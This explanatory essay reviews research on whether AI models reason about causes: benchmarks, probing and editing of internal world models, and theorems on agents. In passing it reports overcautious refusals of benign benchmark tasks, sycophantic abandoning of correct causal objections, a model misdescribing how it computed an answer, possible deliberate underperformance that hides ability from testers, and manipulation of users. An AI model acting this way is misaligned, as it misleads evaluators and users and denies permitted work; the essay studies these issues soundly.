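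The wording of the prompt most likely explains the difference, because it had a similar effect when Chen and colleagues first ran the test. GPT-4o scored 52.8% when asked plainly and 75.8% when the prompt told it to extract the causal graph, identify the type of question and work through the derivation. Several models reached nearly 90% with a more detailed method that sets out the steps of counterfactual reasoning and makes the model check its work. A score near 50% may not reflect guessing, since GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories.

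The higher scores are not conclusive either. Clarke and colleagues' random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, and only two of Wang and colleagues' six models beat it by more than one percentage point. GPT-5.5 can therefore score 50% or 84% on the same benchmark without either score showing whether it reasons about causes.

Yes-or-no questions are also a narrow test of counterfactual reasoning. Wang and colleagues wrote 220 open-ended ones, such as what would have happened if American women had flown combat missions in the Second World War. GPT-5.4 splits each answer into separate claims, checks whether the text supports the causal links between them, and grades the answer against a checklist. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, and four small models scored between 41 and 44. Common faults included missing causal steps and drifting from the imagined premise. Since nobody knows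 what would have happened, these scores measure how well a model argues for its prediction, not whether the prediction is right.

### New problems, some of them unanswerable

Stronger evidence comes from CausalDS, the test that includes the question about irrigation and soil erosion. Leban and colleagues published it in July 2026 and have since revised it. For each problem, they generate a new causal model, have a language model write a story around it, and check the story against the causal graph. The model under test gets the story and often a table of simulated records, some with noisy measurements. It can write and run code but has no internet access.

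The researchers know the hidden causal model, so they know the true effect and whether it can be worked out from the information provided. If it can't, the only correct response is to abstain.

The irrigation story is one such case, because nobody has measured the confounder, the permeability of the subsoil. The subsidy is what economists call an instrument, because it influences whether farmers irrigate and has no other effect on erosion. Economists often use instruments to estimate effects, but to get the average effect across all farms, they need a further assumption, for example that irrigation adds the same amount of erosion everywhere. The story includes no such assumption, so the correct response is that the average effect cannot be determined.

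The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect can be worked out when it cannot, and it usually involved an instrumental variable. Some of these errors may reflect a convention more than a failure to reason, since people who use instrumental variables often leave unstated the extra assumption needed to work out the effect.

The researchers gave twelve models two exams, three times each. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, with a mix of tasks based largely on published causal studies and existing tests. The hard exam has 200 tasks, with more difficult causal structures and noisier data. The table gives the average share of tasks passed by seven of the models, counting only tasks with a simple right or wrong answer.

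| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 66.5% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

On the realistic exam, models differed mainly in how well they judged when to abstain. Most models answered nearly all of the answerable questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra was also right about whether to abstain 96% of the time, while the other eleven models were right between 29% and 73% of the time. When asked to draw the causal graph that a story implied, models got it exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts, so reading the story was not the obstacle.

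On the hard exam, GPT-6 Astra passed every right-or-wrong task about interventions and 82% of those about counterfactuals. It was weakest at judging whether a treatment had helped or harmed the people who received it, answering correctly 64% of the time when the question had an answer. Its numerical estimates were weaker than its decisions. It came fourth overall, mainly because its uncertainty ranges were too narrow, a fault all twelve models shared.

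GPT-6 Astra's 96.1% on the realistic exam is based on only 34 tasks, and its 90.4% on the hard exam is based on 97. If each task were an independent trial, a model with a true pass rate of 90% would get at least 33 of 34 right about 13% of the time. The result is good evidence of a strong ability, but not a precise measure of it.

Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam is also misleading because refusals lowered it. The company's safety system blocked some of the tasks, apparently because the invented stories resembled dangerous requests, and missing answers to right-or-wrong tasks counted as failures. For the hard exam, the researchers first screened 686 scenes and excluded the 67 that triggered a refusal. Claude Fable 5.1 then had the second-highest pass rate of the twelve models. The exams differ in other ways, so refusals may not explain the whole change.

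CausalDS might have patterns of its own, as CLadder does, but this is less of a concern because changing the story and variable names, while keeping the causal model, made little difference to the scores. A model that had merely learned to produce confident causal answers would also fail the many tasks where it should abstain. GPT-6 Astra's results are therefore the best evidence here that a current model can reason about causes in unfamiliar cases. Later models may be harder to judge, because the code and the answers to the realistic exam are now public.

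### Models that reason about causes only when reminded

Unlike exam questions, users' causal questions often aren't labelled as causal. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "rung collapse" for answering an interventional or counterfactual question with evidence that only supports an observational answer. Judging the clinic's treatment by its overall recovery rates would be an example.

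Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether the setting of a request affects how cautious models are about causal claims. Okumura gave four models six business scenarios in which a correlation did not establish a cause. In one, employees wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time. Okumura asked for an academic examination of the causal relationships in one prompt, and in another gave the same figures but asked for advice for a management meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder.

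The models were cautious in 92% to 100% of the academic cases but only 7% to 18% of the advice cases. Almost all of the cautious advice came from the one scenario in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five, where the user already had a course of action in mind, only one response in 200 was cautious. Okumura then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships". This reminder did not mention confounders, but afterwards 73% to 100% of responses were cautious.

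The study doesn't isolate the effect of helpfulness, because the academic prompt and the reminder both mentioned causal relationships and the advice prompt did not. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the tested models, graded all the responses, and Okumura checked only 50 of the grades by hand. Still, the difference is large, and it shows that models can fail to use causal reasoning they are capable of.

Social pressure can have a similar effect. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) used 454 cases from Geng and colleagues' collection and found that models often dropped a correct objection to a causal claim when the user disagreed. Sometimes the model identified the confounder in its written reasoning but still accepted the claim in its final answer.

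Chang also found the opposite problem in GPT-5.2, which answered "it depends" to 92% of the counterfactual questions. It rejected 20% of the invalid counterfactual claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Chang then had a second model, without access to the correct answers, check whether each answer followed from the reasoning given for it. If it did not, GPT-5.2 had to try again, using the criticism and a more structured format. It then hedged less and judged more claims correctly. GPT-3.5 did not improve, because it could not produce a coherent derivation.

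Chang concludes that the procedure distinguishes models that have the relevant knowledge but hedge from models that lack it. This conclusion may be too strong, because the structured format requires a model to list the variables and sketch the causes, which could improve its reasoning as well as reveal knowledge it already had. Still, someone who had seen only GPT-5.2's first answers would have underestimated the model.

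### What a test of absence would need

A developer who tried to withhold causal reasoning from a model would want to certify that the model no longer had it. A low test score would not be enough to show this, because it could result from a terse prompt, a refusal, hedging or a question that did not prompt the model to think about causes. Even if the developer's procedure lowered the model's CLadder score from 95% to 50%, it might have removed only shortcuts that contributed to the high score, or the model's familiarity with that style of question, and left the reasoning intact.

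The developer would first have to specify which kinds of reasoning to withhold, and on which subjects. The tests above cover soil erosion, invented words, business decisions and alternative history. None focuses on how people would respond to the model's own messages, which is the prediction that matters most for deception and manipulation.

The questions should also come in matched sets that a shortcut cannot solve, such as the two clinics from earlier. Their tables are identical, but severity came before treatment at the first clinic and after it at the second, so doctors should treat everyone at the first and no one at the second. A model that ignores the order of events will give the same answer to both and get one wrong, while one that guesses at random will get both right a quarter of the time. A third version could leave out how the numbers arose, so that the right response is to abstain.

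Such questions are useful only if models have not trained on similar ones. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the questions and the program that generates them private. If the questions are public, they recommend comparing language models with a simple program trained on the same data. If a random forest can answer the questions, a language model's failure to answer them is little evidence about its causal reasoning.

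Testers would then have to try hard to bring the ability out by giving the model time to reason, letting it run code, reminding it to think about causes, trying structured prompts, and allowing repeated attempts. When Leban and colleagues gave three models ten attempts at each of 45 tasks, the two weaker ones, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, came close to GPT-6 Astra on right-or-wrong tasks if one success in five counted as a pass, but fell far behind if all five had to succeed. Someone checking that an ability is gone should use the one-in-five score, after allowing for lucky guesses, even though the all-five score is more useful for choosing a reliable assistant.

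A prompt that sets out every step of counterfactual reasoning may supply the ability that the developer is testing for. If the model succeeds only with such a prompt, testers should report this as recovery, separately from evidence that the model could already do the reasoning. They should also report refusals and abstentions separately from wrong answers.

A model that scores at chance level may still have a weak ability to answer the questions. If it solves some share of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, it will score 50% plus half that share. In Clarke and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3% on CounterBench, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, so it could have been solving up to about 6% of the 1,200 questions. Questions that are almost impossible to guess would give a tighter limit. If a model failed 300 of them in a row, and each was an independent trial,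 the testers could be 95% confident that its success rate was below about 1%. Whether that is low enough depends on how the system is used, since a system that talks to millions of people could do harm even with an ability that rarely works.

A low score may understate what a model can do, which is a bigger worry than sampling error. GPT-5.5's score of 50.3% was statistically precise, but the same model scored 84% when another group tested it. A model might also answer wrongly on purpose. No set of questions could rule that out, although evidence from inside the model might help. A developer could honestly certify, at most, that skilled testers using stated methods and a stated amount of effort could not get the model to reason about causes.

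## Do models build internal models of the world without being asked to?

A model may have an ability that its answers do not show, so researchers also look inside the network. Several have found a world model there, meaning information that can be used to predict how an environment changes, including in response to actions. Nobody designed these world models, and the networks were trained only to predict the next item in a sequence or to earn rewards. But other researchers have found networks that perform well despite having badly incomplete world models.

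*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that "world model" can mean many things, from video generators to simulators. It also explains how a world model could arise from predicting text. Depending on where a passage breaks off, predicting the next words may require working out what someone will do, what an action will lead to, or which action produced a known result.

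### Reading a network's activity and changing it

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To find out whether the activations contain some fact about the world, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that predicts the fact from the activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the information. Researchers usually also try the same kind of probe on an untrained network, because even random processing preserves some information about the input.

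A probe provides observational evidence of which activations correlate with which facts, but the network may not use that information. The input is a confounder because it affects both the activations that the probe reads and the network's output. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers apply Pearl's do-operation to the activations. They change the activations, keep the input fixed, and check whether the output changes as it should if the fact were different.

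### A board that nobody described

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs already on the board, and a single move can change many of those colours.

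The network, Othello-GPT, was trained only to predict the next move in lists of squares such as C5, taken from 20 million games in which the moves were legal but otherwise random. It was given no board, rules or information about which squares are next to each other. After training, its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, a quarter of the possible games, it still made errors only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

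They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe, a small neural network, was wrong on about 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. This left some room for doubt, because a more complex probe might compute part of the board itself instead of reading it from the activations.

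The researchers then edited the network's activations. For a position with a white disc on E6, for example, they changed the activations until the probe read E6 as black, left the list of moves unchanged, and let the network finish its prediction. If the network was using the board encoded in its activations, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6. The researchers did this for 1,000 positions and counted an error for every legal move missing from the predictions and every illegal move among them. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

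Another 1,000 cases used boards that no series of legal moves can produce, so they could not have appeared in training. The average number of errors still fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorizing move sequences does not easily explain this result. The network seems to apply something like the rules of Othello to whatever board its activations represent.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the board was simpler to read than Li and colleagues had thought, because Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not its colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for a probe for black, white and empty. Editing the board was also simpler. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at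 each layer was enough to change a disc's owner, with only 0.10 errors on average. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later reported similar board layouts in all seven language models it trained on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, with up to 99% accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computes the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal board is complete. A simpler rule may be enough by then, because fewer squares are empty and more of the empty ones are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the model's predictions late in the game, so it apparently uses both the board and a simpler rule.

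According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), shallow Othello networks represent the board but don't use that representation to choose their moves. Someone who only probed such a network could wrongly conclude that it has a working world model, so editing the representation is a more important test than probing for it.

### Planning in Claude and in a puzzle-solving agent

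Othello-GPT is a small network with one task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximation of it that is easier to interpret, using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested their conclusions by editing the original model.

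When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led it to answer Austin. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had therefore worked out an intermediate step that isn't in the prompt, although it also used some shortcut from the question to the answer.

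Linking two remembered facts requires no causal reasoning. Writing a rhyme comes closer, because the model has to choose earlier words that make the rhyme possible. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the word whose features they had activated.

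Lindsey and colleagues present these examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, and do not estimate how common they are. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that the model can be wrong about how it reaches an answer. It added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and separately working out the last digit, but when asked how it had done this, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. A tester who relied on a model's explanations could therefore be wrong about how it reasons.

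*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Designers often give agents for such games an explicit model of the environment and a procedure for searching through possible moves. This agent had neither and learned by trial and error over 250 million steps.

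Probes could predict from the agent's activations whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted where the agent itself would walk. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed after reaching an obstacle. When the agent was made to wait five steps before moving, the routes became closer to what it went on to do.

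Editing the agent's activations confirmed that it used these plans. The researchers made 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They edited the activations to remove the short path from the plan and add the first step of the long path. With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. When they edited a box's planned route instead, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

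The study mostly concerns one type of network, whose internal layout mirrors the puzzle's grid, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan this way. But the study is direct evidence that an agent can learn to predict the results of its actions even if its designers don't build in a world model or a planner.

### Looking for causal inference itself

None of these studies involves a confounder or a counterfactual question. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, looked for the answers to causal questions in language models' activations. They used 80 questions that contradict common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The questions came from CLadder, the causal reasoning test described earlier. Models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters gave the answer that followed from the prompt only 35% to 53% of the time. A linear probe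 trained on questions that agree with common sense could read that answer from the same models' activations at least 96.9% of the time.

If the probe is detecting a causal conclusion, a model can reach the right answer internally but fail to give it, which would be another reason not to trust low scores. But the probe may be detecting something simpler. It did almost as well on the smallest model as on the largest, although a model with 72 billion parameters should be much better at causal inference. In the smoking example, the prompt states what smoking does, so the model only has to retain it. Clarke and colleagues' random forest also showed that many of CLadder's answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions. Ding and Zhang ran controls with matched wording and argue that surface cues do not explain the whole result.

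Their edits had mixed results. They compared questions about whether one thing causes another with the same questions reversed, and found the part of the activations that differs between the two versions. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing this part eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. But strengthening it did not reliably change the model's answers. Copying all the activations at one late layer from a matched common-sense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, but activations that late may carry over the other question's answer.

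The study therefore shows that information about causal direction is present and affects the output. The study does not trace the steps of an inference, such as adjusting for a confounder or working out a patient's hidden constitution from what happened to them.

### A street map with impossible streets

A system can make nearly perfect predictions without a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

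To test for something more demanding, they trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route was a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed, and a third from random routes. All three almost always chose legal turns. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

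Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination can continue in the same ways, so a network with a coherent map should treat them alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this test, and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-route network's directions, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Occasional errors did not seem to explain this, because adding errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a much better map.

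Detours also affected the networks differently. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 69% of the time, down from 99% without detours. With 10% random turns, that fell to 8%. The network trained on random routes still produced valid routes 74% of the time when 75% of the turns were random.

Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found an accurate map inside the network trained on random routes. The researchers could read the taxi's position from the network with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and they could also edit it. In each of 200 tests, the taxi was one turn from its destination, and the researchers changed the network's record of its position to another intersection, where a different turn was correct. The network chose that turn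 in 93% of the tests, and never chose it without the edit.

Most of the illegal turns occurred because the network lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. On long routes unlike those in its training data, the pattern for the true position could weaken and another could replace it. Results on the test that compares two routes partly reflected this problem. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues checked, the network had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection, including the 94 that failed the test. Continually strengthening the pattern for the correct position raised the share of rides with no illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of successful trips in a severe detour test from 63% to 72%. Even then, more than a quarter of the detour trips failed, so an accurate map did not guarantee reliable navigation.

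The other two networks did have poor maps. In the table below, the detour results are from Vafa and colleagues, and the other two columns are from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Valid routes with 10% random turns | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Street connections recovered by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 8% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 3% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
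| Random | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The network that found 97% of shortest routes therefore did so without much of a map. It did have a record of the destination's direction, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, and this record affected which turns it chose.

The main difference between the networks seems to be their training data. Random routes include all kinds of turns from all kinds of places, somewhat as a randomised trial gives a treatment to all kinds of patients. Shortest routes never show what happens after a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did poorly. In both cases the random dataset was also much larger, so variety may not be the only reason for the better results.

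### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts the positions of planets had learned Newton's law of gravity. After training on 10 million simulated sequences, the network predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a network with a Newtonian world model should learn this from a few examples.

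The network's force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for formulas to fit these predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Three of the five formulas did not include the distance. The researchers conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb that worked for particular tasks.

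Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced this failure to the way the network received its data. The original design divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated label, so the network had to learn which bins were close together, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as numbers and varied how many past positions the network could use. Its activations closely tracked the size and shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's description of orbits, when it had the last 100 positions, but closely tracked the gravitational force when it had only the last two. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws because they give both the planet's location and its velocity.

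Both kinds of network can predict an undisturbed orbit, and those that could use more past positions were more accurate. Their predictions should differ if something suddenly pushes the planet, which is an interventional question. Newton's laws still give the right path from the new position and velocity, whereas an ellipse fitted mainly to positions from before the push would follow the old orbit. Liu and colleagues expect networks that represent forces to work better in unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test this. They also probed the activations without editing them, so it isn't certain that either network uses the quantities they found.

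Such gaps probably arise because networks learn about the world only as far as their training task requires. When Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but these incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. Language models can have similar gaps. GPT-4, now an old model, solved every puzzle in a set about the seating of three people when the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

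### No component to leave out

A developer cannot keep a world model out of a network by omitting a component, because the design has no separate component for one. Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* makes the general point that language models learn their own strategies during training rather than being programmed directly by people. The developer would instead have to change the training data or the task, or find the world model after training and remove it. Removal could be difficult where, as in the taxi network, thousands of items share overlapping patterns of activity.

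The gaps in these world models are more encouraging for withholding causal reasoning. The network trained on shortest routes was very good at its task with only a fragment of a map, and the ellipse-fitting network predicted orbits better than the one that represented forces. A system that works only in familiar conditions may therefore need less of a world model than feared. But such a system can fail when conditions change. When just one turn in a hundred was random, almost a third of the routes were invalid, and agents that debug programs or run experiments constantly face surprises. Some theorists have proved that sufficiently capable agents must contain a world model, which would limit how much can be withheld from them.

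A system with a patchy world model may still be unsafe. The network trained on shortest routes lacked most of the map but still encoded the direction of its goal. A system might similarly learn which messages bring people closer to agreeing with it, without having a coherent model of what they believe.

A developer also cannot assume that a system that behaves incoherently has no world model. The network trained on random routes behaved as if it had no usable map of Manhattan, and researchers found the map only by probing and editing its activations. They knew what to look for because they had the real street map. Nobody has an equivalent map of how people respond to what they are told, and none of these studies looked for one inside a network.

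## Does a capable agent have to learn cause and effect?

A capable agent does have to learn cause and effect, in one precise sense. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems showing that if an agent copes well with changes to its environment, or with a wide range of goals, its choices reveal how that environment works. A developer therefore can't remove this information without making the agent less competent. But both theorems assume a very high standard of competence, which some useful systems don't need to meet.

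The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, is a well-known forerunner of this idea. Writers often cite it as proof that any good controller of a system must have a model of that system. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) argue that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as taking the same action in every state. Their own result, which might be called the adaptation theorem, supports a much stronger claim.

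### Reading a causal model off a series of bets

The adaptation theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision and gets a reward that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone changes the environment, tells the agent what changed, and lets it decide again. Each change is an intervention that sets a variable to a fixed value or alters it by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as swapping yes and no. Random mixtures of these interventions also count. If the agent makes the best possible decision after every such change, then in almost all environments its decisions are enough to work out the causal model of everything that affects the reward.

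Suppose someone bets on whether each patient will recover at the clinic described earlier, where severe patients are more likely to get treatment and less likely to recover. The bettor knows about any change in how the clinic works but nothing about individual patients, and scores one point for each correct bet. If the doctors treat everyone, 70% of patients recover, so the best bet is on recovery. That bet alone shows only that the recovery rate is above 50%.

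To find the exact rate, a questioner mixes two interventions. With probability q, the doctors treat the patient, and otherwise something prevents the patient from recovering. The chance of recovery is then 0.7 × q, so betting on recovery is best if q is above 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%. The questioner asks for the bet at many values of q to find where the bettor switches, then divides 0.5 by that value to get 70%, without asking for a probability or watching a patient.

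Three different causal accounts fitted the clinic's records equally well, and each has its own switching point.

| How the records arose | Recovery if doctors treat everyone | Share of "treat everyone" at which the best bet switches |
|---|---|---|
| Severity affects treatment and recovery | 70% | 71% |
| Treatment makes cases severe | 58% | 86% |
| A hidden factor fixes all three | 64% | 78% |

At a share of 75%, the right bet is on recovery in the first case and against it in the other two. Someone with only the records could not be sure which bet was right. Richens and Everitt conclude more generally that if the training data do not determine the causal relations, no training method can guarantee an agent that copes with all these changes. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that records alone almost never determine the effects of actions, so it also limits how robust an agent can be.

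The same method uncovers the rest of the clinic, working backwards from the reward. The questioner first fixes both severity and treatment, and finds the recovery rate for each of the four combinations. (For rates below 50%, the second intervention has to force recovery instead of preventing it.) Next, the questioner makes every case severe, lets the doctors treat whom they like, and learns from the bets that 46% recover. Severe patients recover 50% of the time with treatment and 30% without, so the doctors must be treating 80% of them. If every case is mild, 82% recover, so the doctors must be treating only 20%. Severity therefore affects treatment, whereas doctors who tossed a coin would treat half the patients either way.

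Richens and Everitt prove that a questioner can repeat this for every variable that affects the reward, including those the agent never observes. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes how widely the reward varies but not its average, and so never changes the best decision.

The result also has an approximate version, since real agents make mistakes. If the agent's regret is always small, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most proportional to it. A bettor who may lose up to 0.05 points per bet, compared with the best possible bettor, could switch anywhere between 68% and 75%. The questioner's estimate of the recovery rate would then be between 67% and 74%. Such errors can hide weak causal links, but the method never yields a link that does not exist.

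Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions, the method got the direction of causation right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They simulated the agents by calculating the best decision and adding permitted errors, so the experiment tested the method without using agents that had learned anything.

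They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make low-regret decisions after any of these changes and for any reward that depends on the same variables. An agent trained for one purpose could therefore have the information needed for quite different ones.

### Many goals in one environment

The bettor's bets don't affect the clinic, but most AI agents act, see what happens, and act again. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem for this kind of agent, which might be called the goal theorem. In it, the environment stays the same and the goals vary.

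The environment is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent can see which. Each action moves it to another state with a fixed probability, P. A goal is a series of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series, and n is the number of steps in the longest one. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal of up to n steps is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine every transition probability, with an error of at most

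√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle 11-step goals, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate on 1,001-step goals would encode the probability to within 0.07.

These are answers to interventional questions, because they state what will happen if the agent takes a certain action. Suppose a sales program's compliments persuade 70% of undecided customers to buy. A questioner gives the program a goal that it can achieve in two ways, both of which require it to compliment every customer:

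- show a red screen, then sell to at most k of the next ten customers;
- show a green screen, then sell to more than k of them.

The program can only pick the likelier outcome. Green succeeds 65% of the time when k is 6, and red succeeds 62% of the time when k is 7. The best possible program therefore switches from green to red at 7, and 7 out of 10 is the rate at which compliments work. Longer goals involve more customers, so they give a more precise estimate of this rate. An imperfect program may switch a little early or late, and the formula allows for this.

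Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of this method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table shows the average error.

| Training steps | Goals of up to 10 steps | Up to 50 steps | Up to 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
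| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

For comparison, an action with five equally likely outcomes gives each a probability of 0.2. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, a case where the theorem guarantees nothing. Goals of more than 50 steps made little difference, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents themselves had learned.

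The experiment is weak evidence that agents develop world models without being designed to, because these agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The Sokoban agent described earlier is better evidence, since it had no built-in model or planner.

### Random choices and hidden states

The goal theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

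A sales program that chooses between red and green by tossing a coin achieves at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices reveal nothing about its customers. Cifuentes's result, which allows for random choice, therefore covers only failure rates below one half, and its error bounds are larger than those for agents that don't choose at random. When the probability being estimated is 0.5, the failure rate is 0.1 and the goals have 101 steps, the bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

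Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that does not choose at random. Suppose a questioner asks the sales program either to sell to the next three customers in a row or to fail with the next one. If 70% of customers buy, the chances are 34% and 30%, so the best program chooses the three sales. If it needs four sales in a row instead, the chance falls to 24%, so it chooses the failure. From these two choices, the questioner can work out that between 68% and 72% of customers buy.

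The result about hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that acts at random will eventually be in the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires. Only its first decision, such as red or green, takes any knowledge. The goals also refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result might not hold if agents were penalized for slowness, and that agents might not need to know the underlying world if their goals concerned only what they could observe.

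Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* addresses hidden states differently. It assumes that the environment can restart, which allows repeated questioning, and recovers a model of what the agent will observe. This may be closer to a chatbot's position, since a chatbot sees what people write but not what they believe. Such a chatbot would have to predict replies, and it could use those predictions to manipulate people without an accurate model of their beliefs.

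### What the theorems assume

The two theorems differ in what they require of the agent and its environment.

| | Adaptation theorem | Goal theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The environment | The goal |
| What the agent's decision affects | Only the reward | The state of the environment |
| What the agent knows | Exactly what has changed | The goal and the current state |
| Required competence | Low regret after any mixture of simple interventions on any variable | Limited failure rate on every goal of up to n steps |
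| Environment | Finite, with all common causes included, and with no decision that is best in every case | Finite and unchanging, with every state reachable from every other |
| What a questioner can recover | The causal model of everything that affects the reward | The probable results of each action |

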